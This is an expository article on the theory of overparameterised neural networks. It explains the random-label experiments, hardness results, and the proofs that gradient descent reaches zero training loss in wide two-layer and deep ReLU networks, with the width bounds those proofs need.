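# Overparameterised neural networks: what is proved about gradient descent and generalisation, and under which assumptions

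## Why fitting the training data needed an explanation

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the network's error on a set of training examples. Researchers call a network overparameterised when it has many more weights than training examples. Theory in the mid-2010s did not predict how well such networks would do. Gradient descent, a simple downhill search, could in principle get stuck, but it brings their training error to zero. Many of the trained networks also classify new examples well, even though they have enough weights to memorise the training examples. From 2018 on, several groups proved that gradient descent quickly reaches zero training error if the network is wide enough. Related theorems cover accuracy on new examples under further assumptions.

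### Networks, loss and descent

The simplest network in these theorems has one hidden layer. Du, Poczós and colleagues (2018), in *Gradient Descent Provably Optimizes Over-Parameterized Neural Networks*, write it as

f(x) = (1/√m) · Σᵣ aᵣ · max(0, wᵣ·x), with r running from 1 to m.

The input x is a list of d numbers, such as the pixel values of an image. Each of the m hidden neurons takes the dot product of x with its own weight vector wᵣ, then applies the rectified linear unit (ReLU), max(0, z), which keeps positive values and replaces negative ones with zero. The network's output is a weighted sum of the results, and m is its width. A deep network stacks L hidden layers, each feeding the next, and has roughly L·m² weights, far more than its width. In the theorems, "overparameterised" has the stricter meaning that the width exceeds some stated polynomial in n, the number of training samples.

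Given n inputs xᵢ with labels yᵢ, the training loss is half the sum of the squared errors, F(W) = ½ Σᵢ (f(xᵢ) − yᵢ)². Some papers also divide by n. A global minimum is a setting of the weights W that makes F as low as possible for that network. The population loss is the expected error on new samples from the same source. Users care about this loss, but nobody can compute it from the training data.

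Gradient descent starts from random weights W and repeatedly takes a small step in the direction that reduces the loss F fastest: W(k+1) = W(k) − η∇F(W(k)), where η is the step size. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) estimates the gradient ∇F from a few random samples at each step, which takes far less computation. If the loss is convex, meaning bowl-shaped with no separate valleys, small enough steps lead to a global minimum. A ReLU network's loss is not convex, and gradient descent can fail to reach a global minimum even with a single neuron.

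Take f(x) = max(0, wx), with one weight w and two samples, x = 1 with label 2 and x = −1 with label 1. When w is positive, the output is nonzero only for x = 1, and the loss is ½(w − 2)² + ½, with a minimum of ½ at w = 2. When w is negative, the output is nonzero only for x = −1, and the loss is ½(w + 1)² + 2, with a minimum of 2 at w = −1. Between these minima, the loss rises to 2.5 at w = 0. Descent from any negative starting point therefore ends at w = −1, where the loss is four times the lowest possible value. The gradient there is zero, so w = −1 is a critical point. Critical points include global minima, bad local minima like this one, and saddle points, from which the loss still falls in some direction. For losses that are neither convex nor smooth, Du and colleagues knew of no general guarantee beyond convergence to a critical point.

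A network can sum m such neurons, each with a small starting weight of random sign. The neurons with positive weights fit the first sample, those with negative weights fit the second, and the loss goes to zero unless all m weights start with the same sign. The chance of that is 2^(1−m), which is one half for two neurons and 1 in 512 for ten. This simple argument doesn't work in general, because real inputs have thousands of coordinates and the neurons interfere with one another. But the theorems of 2018 have the same form, in that training from a random start has only a small probability of failure if the network is wide enough.

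### Labels that carry no information

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) made the problem pressing with a simple experiment in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*. They replaced every label in CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 training images in ten classes, with a class drawn at random, so the labels no longer had any relation to the images. They then trained standard networks with SGD, using the same settings as for the true labels. The figures below come from runs without any of the usual methods for preventing overfitting.

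| Network | Weights | Test accuracy, true labels | Training accuracy, random labels | Test accuracy, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception | 1,649,402 | 85.75% | 100% | 9.78% |
| Small AlexNet | 1,387,786 | 76.07% | 99.82% | 9.86% |
| Three hidden layers of 512 neurons | 1,735,178 | 52.39% | 100% | 10.48% |
| One hidden layer of 512 neurons | 1,209,866 | 50.51% | 99.34% | 10.61% |

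Guessing among ten categories gives 10% accuracy. Zhang and colleagues also trained a larger Inception network on ImageNet, which has 1.28 million training images in 1,000 categories, and it fitted 95.20% of the random labels without any retuning. Networks also fitted images whose pixels were pure noise. When only a fraction of the labels was random, the networks fitted all the labels, and test error rose steadily as that fraction increased.

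Classical learning theory explains a small gap between training and test error by the limited flexibility of the family of functions being fitted. If an inflexible family fits 50,000 images, it has probably captured a real regularity. A family with 1.6 million weights is flexible, but the explanation could still hold if gradient descent reached only a small, simple part of it. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, explain why the results with random labels rule this out. If the reachable functions were that limited, they could not match arbitrary labels, and the training error would have stayed high.

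Zhang and colleagues found that optimisation stayed easy even when generalisation was impossible, and concluded that whatever makes optimisation easy cannot be what makes networks generalise. The puzzle of generalisation may not be specific to neural networks. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) argues this at length, and Zhang and colleagues fitted the MNIST dataset of handwritten digits exactly with a kernel method, which is a linear model in a transformed feature space, and got a test error of 1.2%. But reaching zero training loss with a linear model only requires solving linear equations, so a separate explanation is needed for why ReLU networks can reach it.

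Later work has added detail without changing the finding. In *Memorization in image classification*, Attri and Guth (2026) estimated how many times a network must see each CIFAR-10 image before it fits 95% of the training set. Extrapolating to very large training sets, they found about 10 times for true labels and 35 for random ones, so memorising random labels is slower but still practical. They also trained twenty networks from different random starts on the same random labels. The networks gave the same labels to the training images but different labels, with high confidence, to new ones, which shows that zero training loss does not determine what a network computes on other inputs.

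### Why hardness results do not forbid it

Complexity theory seemed to suggest that fitting the training data would be hard. An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size n, such as n² or n⁶, but not 2ⁿ. Nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm for any NP-complete problem, and finding one for any of them would give one for all. Most researchers believe that none exists. A problem is NP-hard if it is at least as difficult as the NP-complete problems.

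In 1988 Blum and Rivest, in *Training a 3-Node Neural Network is NP-Complete*, showed that training can be NP-complete for a network with two hidden neurons and one output neuron, each of which outputs only yes or no. Their proof turns a known NP-complete problem, Set-Splitting, into a training set. Set-Splitting asks whether a set of objects can be divided into two parts so that no subset on a given list falls wholly inside one part. They write each object as a negative example with a single 1 in its own position, and each listed subset as a positive example with 1s at all its members. The origin is also a positive example. Each hidden neuron defines a plane, and together the two planes must cut off every negative example from the positive ones. The objects cut off by the first plane form one part, and the remaining objects, all cut off by the second, form the other. If one plane cut off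 every object in a listed subset, it would also cut off that subset's positive example. Six extra examples rule out other ways of using the output neuron. A fast method that found fitting weights whenever they exist would therefore solve Set-Splitting fast.

Froese and Hertrich (2023) proved in *Training Neural Networks is NP-Hard in Fixed Dimension* that deciding whether a one-hidden-layer ReLU network can reach zero error is also NP-hard, even when the inputs have only two coordinates. Doron-Arad and Mossel (2026) showed in *Why ReLU?* that training deep ReLU networks is NP-complete when the weights are finite strings of bits, as they are on real hardware, so the hardness does not depend on idealised arithmetic. The problem is probably harder when the weights can be arbitrary real numbers.

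These are all worst-case results. They show that any fast algorithm fails on some training sets, but ordinary data may look nothing like those sets. More importantly, they concern networks whose size is fixed in advance and may be small. Froese and Hertrich assume fewer neurons than samples, because otherwise a perfect fit always exists, provided identical inputs have identical labels. *NP-Hardness of Minimizing Neurons in Two-Hidden-Layer ReLU Neural Networks* (2026) shows that finding the smallest number of neurons that suffices is NP-hard for ReLU networks with two hidden layers. Blum and Rivest had already acknowledged that a training set that is hard for one network might be easy for another.

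Livni, Shalev-Shwartz and Shamir (2014), in *On the Computational Efficiency of Training Neural Networks*, described a way to fit the training data with a very wide network. Their method chooses the hidden weights at random, keeps them fixed and trains only the output weights. If the last hidden layer has at least n neurons, its outputs on the n samples will generally be linearly independent, so some choice of output weights fits every label. Finding those weights is a convex problem, which makes training easy by this method, though Livni and colleagues expected networks of that size to overfit. The method also explains little about ordinary training, in which the hidden weights change too.

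Some learning problems remain computationally hard however wide the network is. Livni and colleagues review results showing that, under cryptographic assumptions, no efficient algorithm can always predict new data well, even if a small network with one hidden layer produced the labels and the algorithm may output any predictor. A theorem that guarantees accuracy on new data therefore has to assume something more about the data or about the network that produced the labels.

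### Four claims that are easy to run together

"Overparameterised networks can be trained" may mean any of four things, each supported by different evidence: that a network with zero training loss exists, that gradient descent finds one, that it does so in reasonable time, or that the trained network predicts new data well.

It is easy to prove that a large enough network can fit the training data. Zhang and colleagues show that a ReLU network with one hidden layer and 2n + d weights can fit any labels on n distinct inputs of dimension d. They project the inputs onto a line where no two coincide, and sort them. They then give each of n neurons a threshold just below one of the projected points, so that the first neuron responds to every point, the second to all but the first point, and so on. This lets them set the output weights one at a time, each fitting the label at its own point without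 changing the output at earlier points. For CIFAR-10, with images cropped to 28 by 28 pixels in three colours and the class written as a single number, this takes about 102,000 weights. Every network in the table above has more than ten times as many.

Gradient descent does not always find such weights. Safran and Shamir (2017), in *Spurious Local Minima are Common in Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks*, used one small ReLU network to generate labels and trained a second to imitate it. When both networks had the same number of neurons, from 6 to 20, they proved that bad local minima exist and found that gradient descent often ended in them. This was much rarer when the second network had one extra neuron, and it never happened with two or more, in 1,000 runs for each combination of sizes up to 20. Arjevani and Field (2022), in *Annihilation of Spurious Minima in Two-Layer ReLU Networks*, later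 proved that adding neurons can turn a bad minimum into a saddle point, which partly explains these results.

For this loss, extra width does not always remove bad local minima. *Removing spurious minima for planar features by skip connections* (2026) constructs a case with two-dimensional inputs and a three-neuron target in which one persists however many neurons are added. These results do not contradict the theorems about finite training sets, because they concern the population loss, where the number of samples is unlimited and no width can exceed it. They are a reason to ask where gradient descent goes from a random start, rather than whether the whole landscape is free of bad local minima.

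The theorems of 2018 take that approach, and they prove both that training reaches a low loss and how quickly it does so. Du and colleagues treat networks with one hidden layer. If no two inputs are parallel and the width exceeds a polynomial in n and two other quantities, then with high probability gradient descent brings the loss below ε in a number of steps proportional to log(1/ε). The proof tracks the network's predictions through an n by n Gram matrix that barely changes during training. Allen-Zhu, Li and Song (2018), in *A Convergence Theory for Deep Learning via Over-Parameterization*, cover networks with L hidden layers, trained by either gradient descent or SGD. Their bounds on width and number of steps are polynomial in n, L and 1/δ, where δ is the smallest distance between two training inputs scaled to length 1. The bound on steps also includes a factor of log(1/ε). They acknowledge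 that the polynomials are large.

Both theorems assume that the labels are bounded, but neither requires them to be related to the inputs. The theorems therefore apply to random labels as well as true ones, as any explanation of the experiment by Zhang and colleagues must. For the same reason, they cannot on their own imply anything about performance on new data.

For prediction on new data, Allen-Zhu and colleagues refer the reader to companion learning theorems. These assume that some unknown target network, usually a smaller one, predicts the data well, and they bound the trained network's population loss relative to the target's. When the labels are random, no target does better than guessing, so the bound doesn't guarantee that the trained network will do better than guessing.

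## Two-layer networks: the proof that training loss reaches zero

Researchers often call a network with one hidden layer a two-layer network because it has two sets of weights. The proof by Du and colleagues for these networks uses only linear algebra and elementary probability. Its main idea is to track the network's predictions on the training samples instead of its weights. The loss depends on the weights in a complicated way, but it is just half the squared distance between the predictions and the labels.

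### The setting

The network is again f(x) = (1/√m) · Σᵣ aᵣ · max(0, wᵣ·x), and the loss is half the sum of squared errors. Every input has length 1, and every label has absolute value at most a constant C. At the start, each coordinate of each hidden weight vector wᵣ is drawn independently from the standard Gaussian distribution (mean 0, variance 1), and each output weight aᵣ is +1 or −1 with equal probability. Training changes only the hidden weights. Fixing the output weights shortens the proof, but the loss is still not convex in the hidden weights.

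The m terms in the sum have random signs and largely cancel, so their sum has a typical size of √m. Dividing by √m therefore keeps the initial predictions at about the same size for every width. It also reduces each neuron's influence on the output to about 1/√m. A wide network can still correct its errors while each neuron moves very little, because if all m neurons move by about 1/√m in helpful directions, the prediction changes by about m · (1/√m) · (1/√m) = 1.

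Let u(t) be the list of the network's n predictions at time t, y the list of labels, and ‖y − u‖² the sum of the squared errors. The theorem involves a number λ₀, defined below, which depends only on the inputs and is positive if no two of them are parallel. Suppose that the width m is at least a constant times n⁶/(λ₀⁴ρ³). Then, with probability at least 1 − ρ over the random start,

‖y − u(t)‖² ≤ e^(−λ₀t) · ‖y − u(0)‖² at every time t.

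### How the predictions move

The proof begins with gradient flow, an idealised form of gradient descent with infinitely small steps. Each weight vector moves continuously according to dwᵣ/dt = −∂F/∂wᵣ, where

∂F/∂wᵣ = (1/√m) · Σⱼ (uⱼ − yⱼ) · aᵣ · xⱼ · 1[wᵣ·xⱼ ≥ 0].

The last factor is 1 if neuron r is active on input xⱼ (wᵣ·xⱼ ≥ 0) and 0 otherwise. Its m·n values, one for each pair of neuron and input, make up the network's activation pattern.

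A prediction uᵢ changes because all the weight vectors move. By the chain rule, duᵢ/dt is the sum over r of (∂uᵢ/∂wᵣ)·(dwᵣ/dt). The gradient of uᵢ with respect to wᵣ is (1/√m) · aᵣ · xᵢ if neuron r is active on xᵢ, and zero otherwise. Each product therefore contains aᵣ², which equals 1, so the random signs drop out. What remains is

duᵢ/dt = Σⱼ Hᵢⱼ(t) · (yⱼ − uⱼ(t)), or in vector form du/dt = H(t)(y − u(t)),

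where Hᵢⱼ(t) is the dot product xᵢ·xⱼ times the fraction of neurons active on both inputs. H is the Gram matrix. Its entry Hᵢⱼ measures how strongly an error on sample j moves the prediction on sample i.

A linear model obeys the same equation with a constant H (NYU Tandon, *Optimizing wide networks*, 2022). The equation can then be solved exactly using the eigenvectors of H, which are the directions that H stretches or shrinks without turning. The error along each eigenvector decays exponentially at a rate equal to its eigenvalue, the factor by which H stretches it.

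Two unit-length inputs at an angle of 60 degrees have a dot product of ½. In a very wide network at its random start, half the neurons are active on each input and a third are active on both, so H has ½ on its diagonal and ⅙ off it. Its eigenvalues are ⅔, for errors that are equal on the two samples, and ⅓, for errors that are equal and opposite. The sum of the two errors therefore shrinks like e^(−2t/3) and their difference like e^(−t/3), so the smallest eigenvalue sets the slowest rate.

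In a ReLU network H changes during training, and no such exact solution is available. But a lower bound on its smallest eigenvalue, λ_min, is enough. The chain rule gives

d/dt ‖y − u‖² = −2(y − u)ᵀ H(t) (y − u) ≤ −2 · λ_min(H(t)) · ‖y − u‖².

If λ_min(H(t)) stays at or above λ₀/2, the squared error falls at a rate of at least λ₀ times its current value, which gives the exponential decay in the theorem.

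The non-convexity of the loss can now prevent convergence only if the smallest eigenvalue of H approaches zero. This can happen in a narrow network. In the one-neuron example of the previous section, a negative weight leaves the neuron inactive on the input x = 1. The row of H for that sample is then all zeros, and the prediction on it never changes, however large its error. The rest of the proof shows that a wide network almost never reaches this state.

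### Keeping the smallest eigenvalue above zero

At the start, each entry of H is an average over m independent random neurons. As the width grows, it approaches a fixed value, which Arora, Du and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Grained Analysis of Optimization and Generalization for Overparameterized Two-Layer Neural Networks*, write as

H∞ᵢⱼ = xᵢ·xⱼ · (π − θᵢⱼ)/(2π), where θᵢⱼ is the angle between the two inputs.

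Let λ₀ be the smallest eigenvalue of H∞. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far an average of independent terms differs from its expected value, shows that with high probability every entry of H(0) is within about √(log(n/ρ)/m) of its limit. If every entry is within ε of its limit, each eigenvalue of H(0) is within nε of the corresponding eigenvalue of H∞. A width of order n² · log(n/ρ)/λ₀² is therefore enough to keep the smallest eigenvalue of H(0) above ¾λ₀.

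The inputs stay the same during training, so H can change only when a neuron switches on or off for some input, which requires wᵣ·xᵢ to cross zero. If wᵣ has moved by less than a distance R, its dot product with an input of length 1 has changed by less than R. The neuron can therefore have switched only if wᵣ(0)·xᵢ was between −R and R. This starting value has a standard Gaussian distribution, so the probability that it falls in that range is at most 2R/√(2π), or about 0.8R.

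Each entry of H involves two inputs, so its expected change is at most 4R/√(2π). Adding up all n² entries gives an expected total of at most 4n²R/√(2π). By Markov's inequality, a quantity that is never negative exceeds 1/ρ times its average with probability at most ρ. So with probability at least 1 − ρ, the total change is no more than 4n²R/(√(2π)·ρ), and no eigenvalue can move by more than this total. Setting it equal to λ₀/4 gives the allowed radius

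R = √(2π) · ρλ₀/(16n²), or about 0.16 · ρλ₀/n².

As long as every weight vector stays within a distance R of its initial value, the smallest eigenvalue of H stays above λ₀/2. The radius R doesn't depend on the network's width.

The trained weights depend on the random starting weights, so a probability bound for one fixed set of weights might not apply to them. Du and colleagues therefore count every neuron that could switch under some movement shorter than R. This count depends only on the starting weights, so the bound holds for all nearby weights at once, including those that training reaches.

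It remains to bound how far the weights move. By the gradient formula, the speed of wᵣ is at most (1/√m) times the sum of the absolute errors, which is at most √(n/m) · ‖y − u‖. If the smallest eigenvalue of H has stayed above λ₀/2, then ‖y − u‖ has been shrinking at least as fast as e^(−λ₀t/2). Adding up the speed over all of training gives

distance moved by wᵣ ≤ 2√n · ‖y − u(0)‖ / (λ₀√m).

(The published bound lacks the factor of 2, which affects only the constant in the final width.) The distance stays finite however long training continues, because the errors that drive the movement decay. It also shrinks as the network gets wider, while the allowed radius stays the same. Li and Liang (2018), in *Learning Overparameterized Neural Networks via Stochastic Gradient Descent on Structured Data*, had already used the fact that wider networks switch fewer neurons, but they needed a greater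 width for a smaller target error, which this proof does not require.

### Why the argument is not circular

The weights stay close to their initial values because the error decays quickly. The error decays quickly because the smallest eigenvalue of H stays above λ₀/2, which in turn holds because the weights stay close to their initial values. Du and colleagues break this circle by considering the first time at which any of these three properties could fail.

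Assume that the network is wide enough for the bound on the distance to be smaller than R. Suppose that some weight vector nevertheless gets as far as R from its start, and let t₀ be the first time this happens. Before t₀, every weight vector was within R of its start, so the smallest eigenvalue of H was above λ₀/2 and the error was decaying. The bound on the distance therefore applies up to t₀, so every weight vector has moved less than R by then. This contradicts the choice of t₀, so no weight vector ever gets that far. The argument relies on the weights moving continuously, so that they can't jump past R.

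This step is easy to state loosely, but Zhu (2026) had to spell it out in *Verifying and Strengthening Neural Tangent Kernel Theory*, which gives a version of the whole argument in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. An earlier version assumed the bound on movement, which left the circularity unresolved. The final version derives the bound by the first-exit argument above. Zhu replaces ReLU with smooth activation functions such as tanh, an S-shaped curve, so H changes gradually instead of when neurons switch. Zhu also trains the output weights and starts with paired neurons that cancel, so every initial prediction is zero.

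Zhu also calculated the widths that the theorem requires for small sets of random inputs. For 16 samples, bringing H(0) close to its limit requires about 2 × 10⁸ neurons, while keeping H close to H(0) during training requires between 2.5 × 10¹⁵ and 5.4 × 10¹⁵ neurons. Almost all of the required width is therefore needed to limit how much H changes during training.

### Where n⁶ comes from

The last ingredient is the initial error. The labels are bounded and the average squared prediction at the start is ½, so the expected value of ‖y − u(0)‖² is at most a constant times n. By Markov's inequality, it is at most a constant times n/ρ with probability at least 1 − ρ. Putting this into the bound on movement gives a distance of about n/(λ₀√(mρ)). The proof works if this is less than the allowed radius:

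n/(λ₀√(mρ)) < ρλ₀/n², up to constants, which rearranges to √m > n³/(λ₀² · ρ^(3/2)), and so m > n⁶/(λ₀⁴ρ³).

Three separate failures are possible, one for each use of a probability bound, but allowing each a probability of ρ/3 changes only the constant.

The required width grows as n⁶ because the bounds contain a factor of n³, and the distance the weights move falls only as 1/√m. One factor of n comes from the bound on that distance, with √n from adding up n errors in the gradient and √n from the initial error. The other two come from adding up the changes in all n² entries of H. A small λ₀ makes training slower, which gives the weights longer to move, and it also reduces the change in H that the proof can allow. Each effect contributes a factor of 1/λ₀, and squaring their product gives the fourth power of λ₀.

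For 1,000 samples, n⁶ is 10¹⁸. The diagonal entries of H∞ are all ½, so λ₀ can't exceed ½. Even with λ₀ = ½, a failure probability of 0.1 and a constant of 1, the formula gives a width of 1.6 × 10²². In practice λ₀ is smaller, and it tends to zero as the training set grows, which *Optimal Rates for Generalization of Gradient Descent Methods with Deep Neural Networks* (2026) raises as an objection to theorems of this kind.

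Some of this width is needed only because of how the proof is done. Du and colleagues used the simplest inequalities they could and expected sharper ones to reduce the width. Song and Yang (2019), in *Over-parametrization for Learning and Generalization in Two-Layer Neural Networks*, kept the argument but replaced Markov's inequality and the sum over entries with tighter estimates, which reduced the n⁶ in the width bound to n⁴.

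Du and colleagues also ran experiments, at widths far below the bound. They drew 1,000 random inputs of length 1 in 1,000 dimensions, gave them random labels, and trained networks of several widths for 100 steps. In wider networks, a smaller share of the activation pattern changed, and the largest distance moved by any weight vector was smaller. These results support the mechanism in the proof but don't establish how much width it needs. The wider networks also converged faster, which the theorem doesn't predict, since its rate depends on λ₀ and not on m. Du and colleagues attribute this to H being more stable in a wider network, so that its smallest eigenvalue stays larger.

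### From continuous motion to finite steps

Gradient flow is an idealisation, and defining it for ReLU networks takes some care. ReLU has no derivative at zero, so when a weight vector is exactly perpendicular to an input, the flow could continue in more than one way. *On the Banach spaces associated with multi-layer ReLU networks* (2020) gives an example with one neuron and one sample, where one solution never moves and another brings the loss to zero. According to *Gradient flow dynamics of shallow ReLU networks for square loss* (2022), a solution is guaranteed to exist for all time only if the derivative at zero is set to 0, and even then it may not be unique. The formula used by Du and colleagues sets this derivative to 1.

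They acknowledge in a footnote that the flow is, strictly speaking, a differential inclusion, an equation that allows a set of directions at each point. *Benign Overfitting of Two-Layer ReLU Networks in Fixed Dimension through Localized Initialization* (2025) proves that solutions of such an inclusion exist for all time and that the chain rule for the predictions holds at almost every moment, as the derivation of du/dt requires.

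Ordinary gradient descent avoids this problem, because any fixed convention at zero gives a definite next step. Du and colleagues prove that, with the same width and a step size η of order λ₀/n², the predictions u(k) after k steps satisfy

‖y − u(k)‖² ≤ (1 − ηλ₀/2)^k · ‖y − u(0)‖².

With finite steps, the proof must also handle neurons that switch partway through a step and steps that overshoot. To handle switching, it divides the neurons into two groups for each input. Those that started far enough from zero on that input can't switch while the weights stay within R, so their effect on the prediction is exactly linear and gives the same Gram-matrix term as before. The remaining neurons are few, and ReLU's output never changes by more than its input, so their effect is a small error term. Overshooting adds a term of at most η²n² times the current squared error.

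Song and Yang give explicit constants for this calculation. One step multiplies the squared error by at most

1 − ηλ₀ + 16ηnR + η²n².

The term −ηλ₀ is the progress made through H, 16ηnR comes from neurons that might switch, and η²n² comes from overshooting. With R = λ₀/(64n) and η = λ₀/(4n²), the last two terms each equal ηλ₀/4. Together they cancel half of the progress, leaving the factor 1 − ηλ₀/2. This R is larger than the radius above because it comes from tighter estimates, but the calculation has the same form in both papers.

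The proof now uses induction instead of the first-exit argument. If the error has shrunk by the stated factor at every step so far, the lengths of those steps are bounded by a geometric series, so no weight vector has moved more than 4√n · ‖y − u(0)‖/(λ₀√m). In a wide enough network this is less than R, so the next step also shrinks the error by that factor.

The theorem requires about (n²/λ₀²) · log(1/ε) steps to reach error ε. This is polynomial time but can still be very slow. With 1,000 samples, λ₀ = ½ and the constants of Song and Yang, reducing the squared error by a factor of 100 would take about 150 million steps, largely because the step size is so small. *Understanding Modern Techniques in Optimization* (2021) cites a later analysis that allows a step size of about one over the largest eigenvalue of H∞. That eigenvalue is at most n/2, so the permitted step is larger by a factor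 of at least order n/λ₀.

### Training both layers

Du and colleagues extend the result for gradient flow to networks whose output weights are also trained. The predictions follow du/dt = (H + G)(y − u), where G is a second Gram matrix that comes from training the output weights. Gᵢⱼ is the product of a neuron's outputs on xᵢ and xⱼ, averaged over all neurons. Like any Gram matrix, G has no negative eigenvalues, so adding it to H can't slow the decay of the error.

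Here aᵣ² no longer equals 1, and it appears in the entries of H. The proof must therefore also show that the output weights stay within about λ₀/(16n²) of their starting values. An output weight moves faster if its neuron has a large output, and the largest initial output grows slowly with the number of neurons. This adds a factor of log(m/ρ) to the required width but doesn't change the rate of convergence. Du and colleagues don't give a version of this result for finite steps.

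### What the theorem does not cover

The theorem covers full gradient descent but not SGD. In *Stochastic Gradient Descent Optimizes Over-parameterized Deep ReLU Networks* (2018), Zou, Cao and colleagues proved that SGD converges for deep networks that sort inputs into two categories. Their work appeared at about the same time as that of Allen-Zhu and colleagues.

The proof also does not cover networks with more than one hidden layer. Du and colleagues end their paper by sketching how the method might extend to them. Each layer would contribute its own Gram matrix, and training would succeed if the smallest eigenvalue of the sum stayed above zero. They conjecture that it does when the network is wide enough. A follow-up paper, *Gradient Descent Finds Global Minima of Deep Neural Networks* (2018), develops the approach.

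The theorem also holds for random labels, so it implies nothing about predictions on new data. The guaranteed rate is the same for true and random labels, because the labels enter the proof only through the size of the initial error. Real networks fit true labels faster. Arora and colleagues explain the difference by tracking the error along each eigenvector of H∞, as in the example with two inputs. In two-class subsets of MNIST and CIFAR-10, the true labels lay more along the eigenvectors with large eigenvalues than random labels did, and errors along those eigenvectors decay quickly.

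The stated width is sufficient, but narrower networks may also reach zero loss, perhaps with their weights moving much further than R. This proof can't show whether they do.

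## Deep networks: the polynomial-time theorem

In a deep network, changing one layer alters the inputs to every later layer. A small change that doubled at each layer would grow about a billionfold over 30 layers, and a proof that allowed for such growth would need a width and training time exponential in depth. Allen-Zhu and colleagues proved that this growth does not occur in wide ReLU networks near their random initialisation, so their proof needs only a width and training time polynomial in depth.

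### The network and the two theorems

Their network has an input matrix A, hidden matrices W₁ to W_L, and an output matrix B. For an input x it computes

h₀ = φ(Ax), then h_ℓ = φ(W_ℓ · h_(ℓ−1)) for ℓ = 1 to L, and finally the output B·h_L,

where φ applies ReLU to each coordinate. Each h_ℓ is a list of m numbers and the output is a list of d numbers, so in this section d counts outputs rather than inputs. The loss F is again half the sum of squared errors. The entries of A and the hidden matrices start as independent Gaussian numbers with mean 0 and variance 2/m, and those of B have variance 1/d.

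Training changes only the hidden matrices, while A and B keep their random values. Allen-Zhu and colleagues chose this because training all the layers together can, at some scales, amount to training the output layer alone, a convex problem that reveals little about deep learning. Their result extends to joint training.

The inputs have length 1 and lie at least δ apart, where δ is at most of order 1/L. The proofs give these explicit requirements, up to constant factors:

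| | Gradient descent | SGD with b samples per step |
|---|---|---|
| Width m | n²⁴L¹²d · log⁵m / δ⁸ | the same when b = 1 |
| Step size η | dδ / (n⁴L²m) | bdδ / (n⁵L²m · log²m) |
| Steps to reach loss ε | (n⁶L²/δ²) · log(1/ε) | (n⁷L² · log²m/(bδ²)) · log(n · log m/ε) |

The probability of failure is at most e^(−c·log²m) for some constant c, which falls faster than any fixed power of 1/m. For larger batches, the required width is divided by the batch size b in the SGD theorem but multiplied by b in its proof. The proof's bound on how far the weights move shrinks as b grows, which suggests that the theorem's version is correct.

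### Why SGD converges so quickly here

SGD usually needs a number of steps that grows like a power of 1/ε, even when the loss is convex, because its gradient estimates are normally still noisy at the minimum. For example, with one weight w and two samples with losses (w − 1)² and (w + 1)², the total loss is lowest at w = 0, but each sample's gradient has size 2 there, so SGD keeps moving away unless its steps shrink. If the losses are instead (w − 1)² and 3(w − 1)², both are lowest at w = 1, so the noise vanishes there.

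An overparameterised network is like the second case because, at zero training loss, it fits every sample exactly, so all the samples' losses share a minimiser. In the proof, the expected squared size of the SGD gradient is at most of order nmF/d, so it shrinks along with the loss F.

A run of unlucky batches can still raise the loss, so Allen-Zhu and colleagues track the logarithm of F. On average it falls by order ηδm/(dn²) per step, and no single step can raise it by more than a fixed amount. Over t steps the average progress grows like t and the random fluctuations only like √t, so the progress eventually outweighs the fluctuations. The extra factor of log²m in the number of steps comes from requiring the guarantee to hold with high probability.

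### Near the start, a large loss means a large gradient

Two theorems about the shape of the loss in a small ball around the random starting weights lead to these guarantees. The ball of radius ω contains all weights for which no hidden matrix has changed by more than ω in spectral norm, which is the largest factor by which a matrix stretches any vector.

For the first theorem, ω is about δ^(3/2)/(n^(9/2)L⁶), ignoring logarithms. With high probability, every point in the ball satisfies

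c₁ · (δm/(dn²)) · F ≤ ‖∇F‖² ≤ c₂ · (Lnm/d) · F, for constants c₁ and c₂.

The lower bound rules out bad local minima and saddle points inside the ball, because the gradient can be zero only where the loss is zero. Allen-Zhu and colleagues call the loss "almost convex" there, but they don't prove convexity. The function w² + 3·sin²(w), for instance, is not convex, yet its gradient is zero only at its minimum.

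The ball is large enough to contain weights that fit the data, even though its radius ω is tiny compared with the spectral norm of the starting matrices, which is about 2.8. The gradient of an output with respect to the weights has norm at least of order √(m/d), so moving the weights by about √(d/m) in the right direction can change that output by about 1. In a wide enough network, this distance is much smaller than ω, which depends on m only through logarithms.

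### Semi-smoothness

A large gradient doesn't guarantee that a step along it reduces the loss. For f(w) = |w|, a step of length η from w = η/4 lands at −3η/4, where f is three times as large, and this happens however small η is. Standard optimisation theory avoids the problem by assuming that the function is smooth, meaning that for some constant β

F(W + V) ≤ F(W) + ⟨∇F(W), V⟩ + β‖V‖² for every change V.

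Here ⟨∇F(W), V⟩ is the change that the gradient predicts. The error in that prediction shrinks with the square of the step, so short enough steps always make progress. A ReLU network has kinks wherever a neuron switches on or off, and no β works. The second theorem replaces smoothness with a weaker property, semi-smoothness, which holds inside the ball:

F(W + V) ≤ F(W) + ⟨∇F(W), V⟩ + s · √F(W) · ‖V‖ + β‖V‖²,

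where β is of order nL²m/d and s is of order ω^(1/3) · L² · √(nm · log m/d).

The extra term accounts for neurons that switch on or off between W and W + V. Both this term and the predicted progress are proportional to the length of the step, so shorter steps don't make the term relatively smaller. But it contains √F, so it shrinks as the loss does. It also contains ω^(1/3), and ω can be smaller in a wider network because the weights move less.

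### From the two theorems to a guarantee

Gradient descent takes the step V = −η∇F. Substituting this into the semi-smoothness inequality, and using the upper bound on the gradient in the error terms, gives

F(new) ≤ F − η‖∇F‖² + C · (η · nL²m · ω^(1/3) · √(log m)/d + η² · n²L²m²/d²) · F.

By the lower bound on the gradient, the progress term η‖∇F‖² is at least of order η · δm/(dn²) · F. The η² term, which comes from overshooting, is smaller than the progress term if η is below about dδ/(n⁴L²m). The ω^(1/3) term, which comes from switching neurons, is smaller if ω is below about δ³/(n⁹L⁶). Under both conditions, each step multiplies the loss by at most 1 − c · δ²/(n⁶L²), which gives the number of steps in the table.

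It remains to show that the weights stay in the ball. As in the two-layer proof, the loss shrinks geometrically, so the step lengths have a finite sum, here at most of order n³√d · log m/(δ√m). This sum is below δ³/(n⁹L⁶) if √m > n¹²L⁶√d/δ⁴, up to logarithmic factors. Squaring gives the required width, n²⁴L¹²d/δ⁸.

Much of this exponent comes from the cube root in the switching term, because removing the root turns a factor of n³ into n⁹. Allen-Zhu and colleagues note that smooth activation functions don't need the semi-smoothness theorem and would allow much smaller powers. They did not try to tighten the bounds for ReLU.

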